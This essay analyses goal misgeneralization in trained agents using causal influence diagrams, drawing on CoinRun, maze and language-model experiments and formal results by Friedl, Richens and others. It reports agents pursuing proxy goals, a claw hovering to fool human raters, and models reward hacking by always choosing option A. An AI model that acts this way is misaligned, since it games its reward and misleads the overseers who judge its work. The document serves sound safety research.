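# When a trained agent's proxy goal is not a variable in the modeler's causal graph

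## Causal diagrams and learned goals that fail under new conditions

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained machine learning system keeps its skills under new conditions but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend, even though training rewarded the intended one. Some researchers analyze this failure with causal diagrams, which are graphs whose nodes are variables and whose arrows show which variables directly influence which. The researchers have to choose the variables, and their choice affects what they can find.

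The example that established the idea comes from the platform game CoinRun. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test how well agents handle unfamiliar levels. The character starts at the far left of each level, and a single coin sits at the far right. Between them are obstacles, some of which move, that kill the character on contact. The coin is the only source of reward, and a level ends when the character dies, collects the coin, or reaches 1,000 time steps.

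Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used reinforcement learning to train an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels of this kind. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts it toward actions that bring more reward. This agent received a reward of 10 for collecting the coin and none for anything else. In every training level, the coin stood at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent learned to play well. The researchers then put the coin in random reachable places and ran the agent with no further training. It still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally went straight past the coin to the end of the level.

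The raw hit rate doesn't show whether the agent was seeking the coin, because a character that runs the length of a level will hit many coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* on 50,000 test levels, and their agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of them. A script that chose at random among moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right collected it in 55.50%. The gap of under four points may reflect only the trained agent's skill at staying alive. In individual runs, they also found the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

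Armstrong's team was promoting a proprietary remedy, so it had some reason to want the ordinary agent to look bad. But a cleaner control supports the same conclusion. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the result with a different training algorithm and then made the coin invisible. Their agent earned nearly the same reward as before, which is hard to explain if it was looking for the coin. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison and reported a lower failure rate than that of a policy that did not respond to the coin, so the coin may still have had a weak influence on their agent.

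Langosco and colleagues found that the failure became much rarer when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Shah and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly within the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. So these agents could learn to chase coins, but in the original training levels they earned the same reward by running to the end.

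### Variables, arrows and interventions

A variable, in this setting, is any quantity that can take different values: where the coin is, which button the agent presses, how warm it is at a weather station. The arrows of a causal diagram run between variables and never form a loop, and behind the arrows stand rules. In the version that Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use, called a structural causal model, each variable V has a function that computes its value:

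V = f(parents of V, noise of V)

The parents of V are the variables with arrows into it. The noise term covers every influence on V that the modeler left out, and the definition requires the noise terms of different variables to be independent. An omitted influence that affects two of the variables can violate this requirement.

An arrow from X to Y in a causal diagram means only that Y *can* depend on X. As *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) points out, a rule may ignore one of its inputs entirely. The absence of any path from X to Y, however, rules the dependence out.

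An intervention is an outside change to the rule that produces a variable's value, and it leaves the other rules alone. A hard intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the rule for X with a constant and so cuts every arrow into X. A soft intervention replaces the rule with another that may still depend on the parents of X.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements. In one case, the wind gauge jams and shows "no wind" from then on. The reading no longer depends on the wind, so this is a hard intervention on the reading. In another, the reports start coming from hotter countries, and the average temperature reading rises from 10°C to 20°C while the standard deviation falls from 5 to 4. The readings still vary, but under a new rule, so this intervention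 is soft. Friedl and colleagues treat both cases as distribution shifts, meaning differences between the conditions of training and the conditions of use. The main attraction of the causal approach here is that it defines "new conditions" precisely, as a specific operation on a specific node.

### CoinRun as a causal influence diagram

A causal influence diagram (CID) describes an agent using three kinds of nodes. Decision nodes, drawn as squares, represent the agent's choices. Utility nodes, drawn as diamonds, represent what the agent is supposed to maximize, which for a trained system is usually the training reward. All other nodes are chance nodes, drawn as circles. Unlike other arrows, those into a decision node show what information the agent has when it chooses.

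A policy is the learned rule that turns the agent's observations into actions. Formally, it is a probability distribution over actions given the decision node's parents. The decision node has no such rule until a policy is specified. The diagram is then an ordinary causal model, and one can intervene on it and compute the effects.

CoinRun fits into four nodes, if one leaves out the obstacles and treats the agent's whole path through a level as a single choice:

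- E, the position of the level's end (chance)
- C, the position of the coin (chance)
- A, the agent's action, here its path (decision)
- R, the reward: 10 if the path meets the coin, otherwise 0 (utility)

Arrows run from E and C into A, because both places can appear on the agent's screen. Arrows run from A and C into R, because the reward depends on whether the path meets the coin. No arrow runs directly from E to R, because reaching the end of a level gives no reward in itself. During training, an arrow also runs from E to C, because the coin is placed where the level ends (C = E).

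Under the rule C = E, the policies "go to C" and "go to E" produce the same path and the same reward on every training level, so the training reward cannot distinguish them however many levels the agent plays. Moving the coin is a soft intervention on C. It replaces C = E with a random draw from the reachable positions, which removes the arrow from E to C and leaves the rule for R unchanged. "Go to C" still earns 10, but "go to E" now earns 10 only when its path happens to cross the coin.

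The timing of the intervention also matters. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) distinguishes interventions made before the policy is settled, which the agent can adapt to, from those made afterwards, which it cannot. Langosco's test moved the coin after training had fixed the policy. The 2% experiment changed the rule for C before training, and training produced a different policy.

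"Go to E" is a proxy goal, meaning one that agreed with the intended goal during training but can diverge from it afterwards. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows how rare levels that distinguish the two goals must be for a proxy to survive training. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is perfect for the proxy does badly on the true goal. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and let ε be the shortfall in average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, that training tolerates. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so it loses at most α on average. If α ≤ ε, the policy is good enough to pass, as in the original CoinRun training, where α was zero.

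The theorem shows only that training could lead an agent to pursue the proxy. Whether it does depends on which of the acceptable policies is easiest for the network and algorithm to learn, and the theorem does not determine that.

### Wrong goal, missing skill or faulty reward

The informal definitions are close to each other. For Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent earns low reward in a new environment because it goes on acting capably while appearing to optimize some other reward. Shah and colleagues speak of a model that behaves as though it is optimizing an unintended goal despite correct feedback in training, and they add that it must still be *able* to pursue the intended goal in the new setting. Both are definitions about behavior. Neither requires the network to contain anything like a stored goal. (Both papers also give formal versions, which need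 a good deal more machinery.)

An experiment that Shah and colleagues report from a three-dimensional simulated world shows most clearly how pursuing the wrong goal differs from incompetence. An agent had to visit colored spheres in the right order, and during training it often had an expert partner that did so. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it lost its skill and got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent skillfully followed it around the obstacles. It kept following despite repeated penalties, although it could observe its own reward and would have scored better by standing still.

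*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives a practical reason to distinguish blunders from planning toward the wrong outcome. When an agent plans with a learned model of its environment, improving that model would usually reduce blunders, but it could make matters worse if the agent is planning toward the wrong outcome.

A faulty reward is a different problem. Ngo and colleagues describe a simulated claw that was trained with human ratings to grab a ball. It learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping, so the raters mistakenly rewarded it. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two problems by the system's score on its reward, which is high if the system is exploiting a faulty reward and low if it has a misgeneralized goal. In the CoinRun diagram, a faulty reward is a bad rule at R, whereas goal misgeneralization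 leaves R correct but the policy aims at something else.

In real cases, it can be harder to tell whether a model learned the wrong goal or its reward favored the bad behavior. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early instruction-following language model from OpenAI that gave detailed advice on shoplifting. It may have learned "be informative" where its trainers meant "be informative about harmless things". But the people rating its answers during training were told to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so the reward may have favored such answers. Shah and colleagues leave the question open.

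In a cleaner language-model case, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, trained models on 1,266 multiple-choice math questions whose correct answer was always option A, then tested them with the options shuffled. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, chose A 99% of the time and got about 26% right, compared with 67% for a copy trained on shuffled options. Some larger models kept their accuracy.

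Some models often worked out the correct number and then picked A anyway. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of such answers was 66% when judged by another language model and 19% when measured by an automatic check of the final number. By either count, the model could still do arithmetic that it did not use when choosing its answer.

### Where the candidate goals came from

The four-node diagram includes two possible goals for the CoinRun agent, the coin and the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues recognized that other goals could also explain its behavior, such as heading for a tall wall that faces left. So they built levels with an end wall that the character could pass through. An agent aiming for the wall should have stopped there or come back. The CoinRun agent reached the wall in 114 runs, and each time it kept moving right and went through.

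That result rules out the wall as the agent's proxy goal. It also fits the diagram poorly, because an agent that carries on past the end of the level is not well described as going to E, and the diagram has no node for a direction such as "move right." The training system's critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead, had learned a different proxy from the agent's, since its estimates peaked when the character was touching the wall.

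It is hard to predict which feature a policy will learn to follow, even in toy mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, matching color over shape, 89% of the time. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran 108 agents through 276 test environments with pairs of colored shapes and found that shape tended to matter more than color. Color and shape were the options in both experiments because the researchers had defined the objects by those two features. A policy responding to some other property of the image would still have favored one object, and the researchers would have recorded that as a preference for color or shape.

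Kenton and colleagues write that the causal model of an agent is often "just assumed by the modeler without much justification". Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, observe that a rigorous account of the failure must define which unintended goal the system is pursuing, and they expect this to require more interpretability work. In CoinRun, the wall hypothesis was tested because someone thought of it and could build an intangible wall. Similarly, the coin and the end of the level are in the diagram because a person looking at the screen sees them. This leaves open what happens to the analysis if the policy tracks neither.

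## How formal definitions take the list of variables as given

Friedl and colleagues define goal misgeneralization in terms of causal influence diagrams. They needed the definition for the related problem of training an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers cannot observe. But the definition applies to any trained agent and is precise enough to show where the modeler's choice of variables matters.

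The definition treats an agent as a function that takes a distribution shift as input and returns a policy. A frozen network returns the same policy for every shift, while a more adaptable system returns different ones. For example, a good weather reporter that learns its wind gauge has jammed will estimate the wind from its other measurements instead. Friedl and colleagues call an agent robustly capable on a set of conditions, with respect to some utility, if its policy is optimal for that utility under each condition.

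### Goals with the same optimal policies in training

Suppose U is the utility used in training and Ũ is another utility. A training environment is ambiguous between U and Ũ if the two utilities have the same set of optimal policies under every training condition. Friedl and colleagues call this goal-environment ambiguity. They say Ũ substantially diverges from U if, under at least one shift, every policy that is optimal for Ũ does very badly on U, but they don't give a numerical threshold for "very badly."

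An agent's goal misgeneralizes under new conditions if the agent is robustly capable with respect to the utility U in training, but under the new conditions does very badly on U while being robustly capable with respect to some other utility Ũ. The first requirement excludes agents that never learned the task. Friedl and colleagues intend the second requirement to exclude agents that merely lose their skill when conditions change.

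Friedl and colleagues' definition needs a restriction on which utilities count as goals, but they do not supply one. If a utility assigns the same value to every outcome, every policy is optimal for it, so even an agent that only walks into a wall is robustly capable with respect to that utility.

In CoinRun, whether the proxy goal counts as diverging from the true goal can depend on details of the diagram. Let U reward meeting the coin and Ũ reward reaching the end of the level. In the four-node diagram, a path can pick up the moved coin and then continue to the end. This path is optimal for both utilities, so Ũ does not substantially diverge from U. In the actual game, collecting the coin ends the level. An agent that collects the coin early never reaches the end, so a policy that is optimal for Ũ has to avoid the coin, and the two goals diverge. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a looser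 test for distinguishing levels, which requires only one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal and does badly on the true goal. The moved coin passes this test in both the diagram and the actual game.

### Lemma 1

Friedl and colleagues use these definitions to prove their Lemma 1, which applies to any training method that may produce any agent that is robustly capable in training with respect to U. If the training environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, the method may produce an agent that goal misgeneralizes.

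The proof constructs an agent that is optimal for Ũ under every possible condition. In training, the optimal policies for Ũ are also the optimal policies for U, so this agent performs perfectly and the method may produce it. Because Ũ substantially diverges from U, there is a shift under which the agent does very badly on U while remaining optimal for Ũ. That shift cannot be one of the training conditions, since the two utilities have the same optimal policies there.

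The lemma is stated with "may" because it assumes that the training method doesn't favor one agent over another when both behave equally well in training. The lemma would no longer apply if even one training condition put the coin elsewhere, because that would break the ambiguity. The earlier theorem about distinguishing levels that are rare enough for training to tolerate covers that case.

Friedl and colleagues apply the lemma to an agent that judges whether code is correct and is rewarded based on a human engineer's verdicts. If the engineer is always right in training, the goals "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would conclude" have the same optimal policies there. Their optimal policies differ when the agent sees code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to spot. A training method that does not distinguish between agents that do equally well in training therefore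 cannot guarantee an honest one, even if all of its feedback is correct.

### Where the variables enter

In the code example, the proof can compare the two goals because the diagram has separate nodes for the code's correctness and the engineer's verdict. The definitions depend on the modeler's nodes in several other ways.

Shifts are interventions on the diagram's nodes, so "every possible condition" means every change to the rules for the variables that appear as nodes. A change in something without a node is either invisible or shows up as an unexplained change in the rule for a node it influences.

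The utilities also depend on the diagram's nodes. Developers can reward only what they observe, so U must be a function of observed variables. Ũ can also depend on unobserved variables, but finding its optimal policies requires calculating its expected value, and the diagram gives probabilities only for its own nodes.

Friedl and colleagues also give the agent a subjective model of its environment, which may have the wrong arrows or probabilities. They assume that this model has the same variables as the true one, and they list this assumption among their limitations. It excludes ontology mismatch, in which an agent and a human describe the world with different sets of variables. Without the assumption, they say, it is unclear what it even means to answer honestly, since someone might ask about "a variable which does not map to anything in your world model."

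Lemma 1 remains true if the diagram lacks a variable, because it establishes only that ambiguity makes goal misgeneralization possible. It doesn't establish that removing the ambiguity rules out goal misgeneralization, so developers who use the diagram as a checklist could stop too soon, when they find no ambiguity left.

Suppose the developers move the coin to a random position in every CoinRun level. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" now have different optimal policies, so the ambiguity they knew about is gone. But suppose the coin is also the only yellow object in training, and the agent has learned to chase yellow things. Color is then a missing variable, a quantity that the policy's goal depends on but that is not a node in the diagram. Within the diagram, "touch something yellow" is the same function as "touch the coin," so the developers have no second utility to compare with U.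 A yellow obstacle would separate the two goals, but adding one is not an intervention on any of the four nodes.

### Recovering a causal model from an agent

It would help if a sufficiently capable agent had to use the same variables as the modeler. The closest result is in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, where Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent that adapts well to a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment. Friedl and colleagues rely on this result when they argue that a highly capable agent's subjective model will be close to the true one.

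Theorem 1 of the paper concerns local interventions, which change a variable's value by a rule that ignores all the other variables, such as setting a temperature to 20°C or adding 5°C to whatever it would have been. The theorem also uses mixtures, which apply one local intervention with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. An investigator who knows an agent's optimal policy under every such mixture of interventions on the environment can work out the arrows and the joint probabilities for every variable that influences the utility, including variables the agent never observes. This holds for almost all diagrams that satisfy the theorem's conditions.

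In a small example of the method, an agent has to decide whether to take an umbrella. The payoff is 1 if the agent takes it in rain or leaves it in dry weather, and 0 otherwise. Rain depends on air pressure, and the agent sees neither before deciding. The investigator knows the payoffs and wants to find p, the probability of rain when an intervention makes the pressure low.

The investigator tells the agent that one of two things will happen. With probability q, the intervention will make the pressure low and leave the weather to follow its usual rule. With probability 1 − q, it will make the pressure low and also force the day to be dry. If p is above one half, the agent takes the umbrella when q is 1 and leaves it when q is 0. At some value in between, it switches. There the expected gain from taking the umbrella is zero:

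q(2p − 1) − (1 − q) = 0, which gives p = 1/(2q)

If the agent switches at q = 0.625, then p must be 0.8. A similar procedure for high pressure might give a probability of 0.3. Since the two probabilities differ, pressure must causally influence rain. Richens and Everitt's proof recovers the whole diagram from switching points like these.

They also prove a version for imperfect agents. If an agent's expected utility is never more than δ below the best possible, its policies approximately determine the environment's probabilities. For small δ, the error grows in proportion to δ, and the investigator may miss some weak causal links.

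### Why the recovered variables are the investigator's

The theorem applies when the agent's decision does not affect the environment variables that influence the utility, and the best policy depends on the environment's probabilities. The investigator must also know the utility function and have a causally sufficient set of variables, meaning one that includes every common cause of its members.

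Friedl and colleagues point out that in cases of goal misgeneralization, the investigator does not know the agent's utility. Suppose the agent does not much mind getting wet, so the umbrella is worth half as much to it in rain as the investigator thinks. With p still at 0.8, the agent switches at a q of about 0.83, and the investigator's error about the agent's goal leads to a wrong conclusion about the weather, that p is 0.6.

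Richens and Everitt note that a causally sufficient set of variables always exists, but the modeler may not have found one, and there may be several. The theorem's shifts cannot reveal a mistake in the list, because they are all interventions on variables already in it. The paper gives "changing the set of environment variables" as an example of a shift that interventions do not naturally represent, and its simplified proof begins by assuming that the investigator knows that set.

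The theorem therefore cannot show that an agent shares the modeler's variables. In the umbrella example, the investigator chose "pressure" and "rain" to describe the interventions and the payoffs. The agent supplied only the value of q at which it switched. It might have predicted rain from the humidity at fifty altitudes, or looked up its decision in a table with an entry for every announced shift. Either way, it would have switched at the same q, and the investigator would have drawn the same arrow from pressure to rain. A second investigator with a finer list of variables could draw a different diagram from the same agent, if the agent also adapts to shifts in those variables.

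Richens and Everitt say that a robust agent's policy is "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that anyone who could answer a causal question with the model could also answer it from the policy. This claim concerns what one can deduce from the agent's behavior and leaves open how the network represents the world.

A later theorem removes one of the restrictions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents whose actions do change their environment. Their agents see the full state and pursue sequences of up to n subgoals, with a success rate of at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The researchers show how to estimate from such an agent's choices the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

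√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this limit falls from about 0.25 at n = 10 to about 0.075 at n = 100. An agent that can handle long sequences of goals must therefore have learned a good deal about its environment. But the modeler still supplies the list of states, and each subgoal the researchers give the agent is a set of states and actions from that list.

### Whether a full state description solves the problem

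One reply is that the problem comes from using such small diagrams. A simulator records the complete state of the game, so perhaps every goal an agent could learn is a function of that state, even if no one has named it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues define a goal as a reward function, which can be any rule that assigns a number to a state, an action and the next state. They also study a form of training that does not require anyone to identify the proxy. It uses regret, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return the policy achieves there.

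Ordinary training maximizes the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax regret training adds an adversary, an algorithm that looks for levels where the agent's regret is high. Suppose a mouse in a maze has learned to run to the top-left corner, where the cheese usually is. Its regret is high on any level where the cheese is reachable but not in that corner, so the adversary selects more of those levels, and the mouse has to learn to look for the cheese.

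In theory, the method gives a strong guarantee. If the policy sees the full state, it is possible to be optimal on every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has an average regret of at most ε on any mix of levels the adversary could choose. The levels the agent meets in use are one such mix, as long as they come from the same space of levels. The agent's return in use is therefore within ε of the best possible. The proof never mentions the proxy. (If the agent sees only part of the state, there may be no policy that is optimal on every level, and the guarantee is weaker.)

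### The maze experiments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three kinds of maze, each 13 squares by 13. The cheese was usually in the top-left corner in the first kind and on a dish in the second. In the third, the mouse needed keys to open chests. Training levels usually had 3 keys and 10 chests, while test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that had learned to value keys for their own sake would waste time collecting them. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in the basic training mix from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%.

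With ordinary training, the agents in the corner and key mazes pursued the proxy until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the training mix. In the dish maze, 1% was enough to prevent this. The regret-based methods generally needed a smaller share. In the corner maze, all of them succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded at lower shares.

The most successful method kept a store of high-regret levels, made random edits to them, and calculated regret exactly by solving each maze. It generalized well in all three mazes at every share above zero. But regret can rarely be calculated exactly outside toy problems. When the same method estimated the best possible return from the highest return it had seen, it did worse than ordinary training in the key maze. The estimates were poor because high returns on that maze's distinguishing levels were hard to achieve by chance.

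The dish maze also shows that a full list of states does not determine which goal an agent will learn. The agent's input was a stack of nine grids, six of which showed the dish's position. The researchers reduced the six to one and left the mazes and rewards unchanged. Even ordinary training then became fairly resistant to the dish proxy when a small share of levels distinguished the two goals. Both goals were functions of the same state, but how the input encoded that state affected which one the agent pursued.

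### What the state and the levels leave out

Even in these small mazes, the state description was incomplete. The corner proxy rewards the mouse the first time it reaches the corner, but the state does not record whether the mouse has been there before. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that adding a flag to the state fixes this. The original state contained everything the true goal depended on, but not everything the proxy depended on. They knew which flag to add because they already had this proxy in mind.

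A more serious limit is that the adversary can search only the levels that the designer has made possible. In the corner maze, a level consists of a wall layout, a starting position for the mouse and a position for the cheese. The adversary can vary only these, so it cannot add a second piece of cheese or change how the cheese appears in the agent's input. If an agent learned to follow some feature that accompanies the cheese on every possible level, its regret would be low on all of them, and the adversary would have no high-regret level to find.

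Experiments with no distinguishing levels in the basic mix show the same limit in practice. In the corner maze, the editing method could at first change only the walls and the mouse's starting position, so the cheese stayed in the corner and the agents misgeneralized. When the researchers also allowed edits that moved the cheese, the method prevented goal misgeneralization, even though every level in the basic mix still had the cheese in the corner. The adversary didn't need to be told about the corner proxy, but the method worked only once the researchers had made the cheese's position editable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume that training on distinguishing levels is possible and that the reward is reliable on those levels.

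Agents can sometimes generalize beyond the levels they trained on. In another experiment, the distinguishing levels in training had the cheese only within a small region around the corner, but some of the regret-based agents still learned to find it anywhere in the maze. Shah and colleagues' CoinRun agent generalized similarly after training with coins in the last fifth of each level. In both cases, the designers had limited the range of a variable they had chosen to vary, so neither experiment tested a feature that stayed the same on every training level.

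## Three ways a learned goal can fall outside the diagram

A policy's goal can involve a missing variable in three ways:

- A combined goal depends on several named variables together, such as whether an object is both yellow and a gem, and no single node represents the combination.
- A finer goal depends on a distinction inside a named variable. The diagram might record only whether an object is yellow, while the policy treats red objects differently from blue ones.
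- An outside goal depends on something that the named variables do not determine, such as where another player is going.

A modeler can study a combined goal with the variables already in the diagram. A finer goal requires a more exact measurement of something the diagram already describes, and an outside goal requires a new node for something the diagram doesn't describe.

*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) provides a way to describe these cases more exactly. Methods that infer causes from data usually start from "a collection of variables" that someone has supplied, and Garrabrant points out that their conclusions depend heavily on this assumption. Garrabrant starts instead from a set of possible states and treats a variable as a partition, which sorts the states into non-overlapping groups, one for each value.

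Two states belong to the same group if every named variable has the same value in both. If the policy's goal has the same value for all states within each group, the named variables determine it, and it is either already a node or a combined goal. If the goal's value differs between two states in the same group, no formula in the named variables can express it.

Finer goals and outside goals both separate states that the diagram treats as identical, so we cannot distinguish the two kinds by partitions alone, but we can by intervening. Making an object "not yellow" means giving it some particular color, so an intervention on that node always sets the finer detail too. If the goal instead depends on something outside the diagram, such as another player's route, we can change the object's color while the route still follows its usual rule.

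### Goals that combine named variables

Let A be 1 if an object is yellow and 0 if not, and let B be 1 if it is a gem and 0 if not. Two separate tosses of a fair coin decide A and B, and the policy then takes the object or leaves it. An investigator sets one of the two variables, leaves the other to its coin, and records how often the policy takes the object:

| The policy takes the object when | A set to 0 | A set to 1 | B set to 0 | B set to 1 |
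|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A and B are both 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| exactly one of A and B is 1 (A xor B) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A policy that takes only yellow gems appears to have two separate goals, one for yellow things and one for gems, because setting either A or B to 1 raises the chance of taking the object from 0 to 1/2. A policy that acts on A xor B appears to ignore both variables, although together they completely determine what it does.

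There are seven ways to split the four joint settings of A and B into two groups. Two of them depend on A alone or B alone, one is A xor B, and the other four each separate one joint setting from the other three, as "A and B" does. So even with only two bits, most yes-or-no goals are combined goals.

The apparent goal also depends on how common gems are, even if the policy stays the same. Suppose the policy still acts on A xor B. If 90% of objects are gems, setting A to 1 lowers the chance of taking the object from 0.9 to 0.1, which looks like a strong aversion to yellow. If only 10% are gems, the same intervention raises the chance from 0.1 to 0.9.

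Programs that infer causal diagrams from data have the same difficulty. Many assume faithfulness, which implies that if two variables look independent in the data, the diagram has no arrow between them. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) gives an example in which two fair coins cause a third variable through a noisy xor. Every pair of these variables is independent, so faithfulness would rule out all arrows between them, but the true diagram has an arrow from each coin to the third variable.

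Investigators often deliberately randomize a variable with a fair coin, which produces exact cancellation when the goal is an xor. The rarity of exact cancellation among possible networks is therefore a weaker reason to dismiss it in experiments. Lee, Krishnamoorthy and Piatkowski (2026), in *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption*, acknowledge that the set of networks that violate faithfulness has measure zero under a standard measure, but add that such results depend on somewhat arbitrary choices.

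Testing the variables in pairs doesn't solve the problem in general. Lee and colleagues describe three fair coins and an outcome that, 90% of the time, equals 1 if the number of heads is odd and 0 if it is even. The outcome is independent of each coin and of each pair of coins, so the dependence shows up only when all three are tested together.

With k binary variables, there are 2^k joint settings, which is 1,024 for 10 variables and just over a million for 20. If any combination is possible, an investigator has to test all of them, because a policy could behave as intended in every setting but one. A narrower hypothesis can require far fewer tests. If the investigator knows that the policy responds without error to whether some unknown subset of the variables contains an odd number of 1s, k + 1 settings are enough, one with every variable at 0 and one for each variable set to 1 while the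 rest stay at 0. Holding the other variables fixed avoids the cancellation that randomizing them causes.

Combined goals can also be hard to find when nothing cancels exactly. In another of Lee and colleagues' examples, the outcome usually equals 1 when exactly one of three variables is 1. Each variable has an effect by itself, but with 100 samples, a standard method that considered candidates one at a time recovered 28% of the relevant variables. A method that considered each candidate along with up to two others recovered all of them. Both methods recovered all the relevant variables with 1,000 samples.

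### Expressing a combined goal

An investigator who has data on A and B together still needs a way of describing goals that can represent combinations of the two. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) discusses a version of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from behavior, that can return only weighted sums of chosen features. No weighted sum of A and B can represent A xor B. If the score for taking an object is aA + bB + c, an xor policy requires higher scores at (1,0) and (0,1) than at (0,0) and (1,1). This is impossible because both pairs of scores add up to a + b + 2c.

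MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness can use any utility function over a chosen set of variables, so it can represent A xor B without a new node if that set includes both A and B.

Asking an honest agent about each variable may not reveal a combination either. In Friedl and colleagues' framework, a question names one variable, and the honest answer is the value the agent considers most probable. Suppose an agent assigns 40% probability to an object being yellow but not a gem, 40% to it being a gem but not yellow, and 20% to it being a yellow gem. It should answer that the object is yellow and that it is a gem, with 60% confidence in each answer. A listener who combined the answers would expect a yellow gem, but the agent considers it 80% likely that the object is yellow or a gem but not both.

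Whether a goal counts as a combination also depends on which variables the modeler started with. Garrabrant calls a set of variables a factorization if each choice of one value per variable picks out exactly one state. If A and B are bits and C = A xor B, any two of these three variables form a factorization of the four joint settings of A and B. A modeler who started with A and C would describe the xor policy with the single node C and would call B a combination, since B = A xor C. Garrabrant counts four factorizations of a set of four states, including the one that uses a single variable with four values, and 1,681 for a set of eight states.

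### Combinations in trained agents

Brown and Young's maze experiments provide some evidence about how often trained agents have goals that combine features. Brown and Young modeled each of 298 agents' choices between colored shapes in two ways. The first model assigned a value to each color and each shape, and added the two to get an object's value. The second assigned a separate value to each of 24 objects. The prediction error was 0.125 for the first model and 0.092 for the second, compared with 0.368 for uniform guessing.

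Adding up color and shape explained most of what the agents did, which is encouraging for anyone who tests one feature at a time. The remaining gap may reflect a special value the agents placed on certain combinations, or it may be partly noise, since the better-fitting model had 7,152 free parameters and the other had 2,980. Brown and Young also predicted agents' choices from their training histories. Adding terms for pairs of features to a simple version of that model reduced the error from 0.179 to 0.164, and this comparison is less open to that doubt because the error was measured on held-out histories.

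In one of Shah and colleagues' experiments, the intended goal was itself a combination. An agent in a grid world gained 1 point for each apple and lost 1 for each collision with a monster. It could also pick up shields, each of which destroyed one monster on contact, so shields were worth collecting only while monsters remained. An agent trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around, so "collect shields" and "collect shields if there are monsters" would produce nearly the same behavior.

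In 200-step test episodes, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters. The agent trained on short episodes then collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes, though it partly adjusted to the change. Shah and colleagues place its goal somewhere between the two. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like the 200-step agent.

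### Learned abstractions

A policy may also respond to an abstraction, which treats many detailed states as one. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes three operations that build simpler causal models from detailed ones. Marginalization drops variables and links their causes directly to their effects. A variable merge combines a group of variables into one, and a value merge combines several values of a variable into one.

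If a policy's abstraction can be built from named variables with these operations, those variables determine it, and it belongs with the combined goals, even if it uses only one variable. The CoinRun agent's "move right" is an example. The four-node diagram treats the agent's path as a variable, and the path determines how far right the agent goes. "Move right" merges all the paths that go equally far.

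Other abstractions cut across the named values. Suppose the diagram sorts objects into yellow and not yellow, while the policy sorts them into bright and dim. If both of the diagram's groups contain bright and dim objects, merging "yellow" and "not yellow" can't produce "bright", so this policy has a finer goal.

### Finer goals and ambiguous interventions

Total cholesterol is a well-known example of a variable that was too coarse. According to *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017), researchers once assigned patients to diets that changed their total cholesterol and got conflicting results, with some experiments finding that higher cholesterol reduced heart disease and others finding the opposite. A diet can raise total cholesterol by raising either low-density lipoprotein (LDL), which is harmful to the heart, or high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which is considered protective.

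*Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) uses the same case to explain why "raise total cholesterol" is an ambiguous intervention, meaning one that can be carried out in several ways with different effects.

Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, state the general rule, which they call the abstract invariance condition. Two detailed values may share one abstract value only if they have the same downstream effects, as described by the abstract variables. In their example, an insurer can offer two cheap plans and an expensive one. A claim is approved with probability 0.9 under one cheap plan, 0.1 under the other, and 0.9 under the expensive plan. An analyst who records only "cheap" or "expensive" cannot determine how a cheap plan affects the chance of approval.

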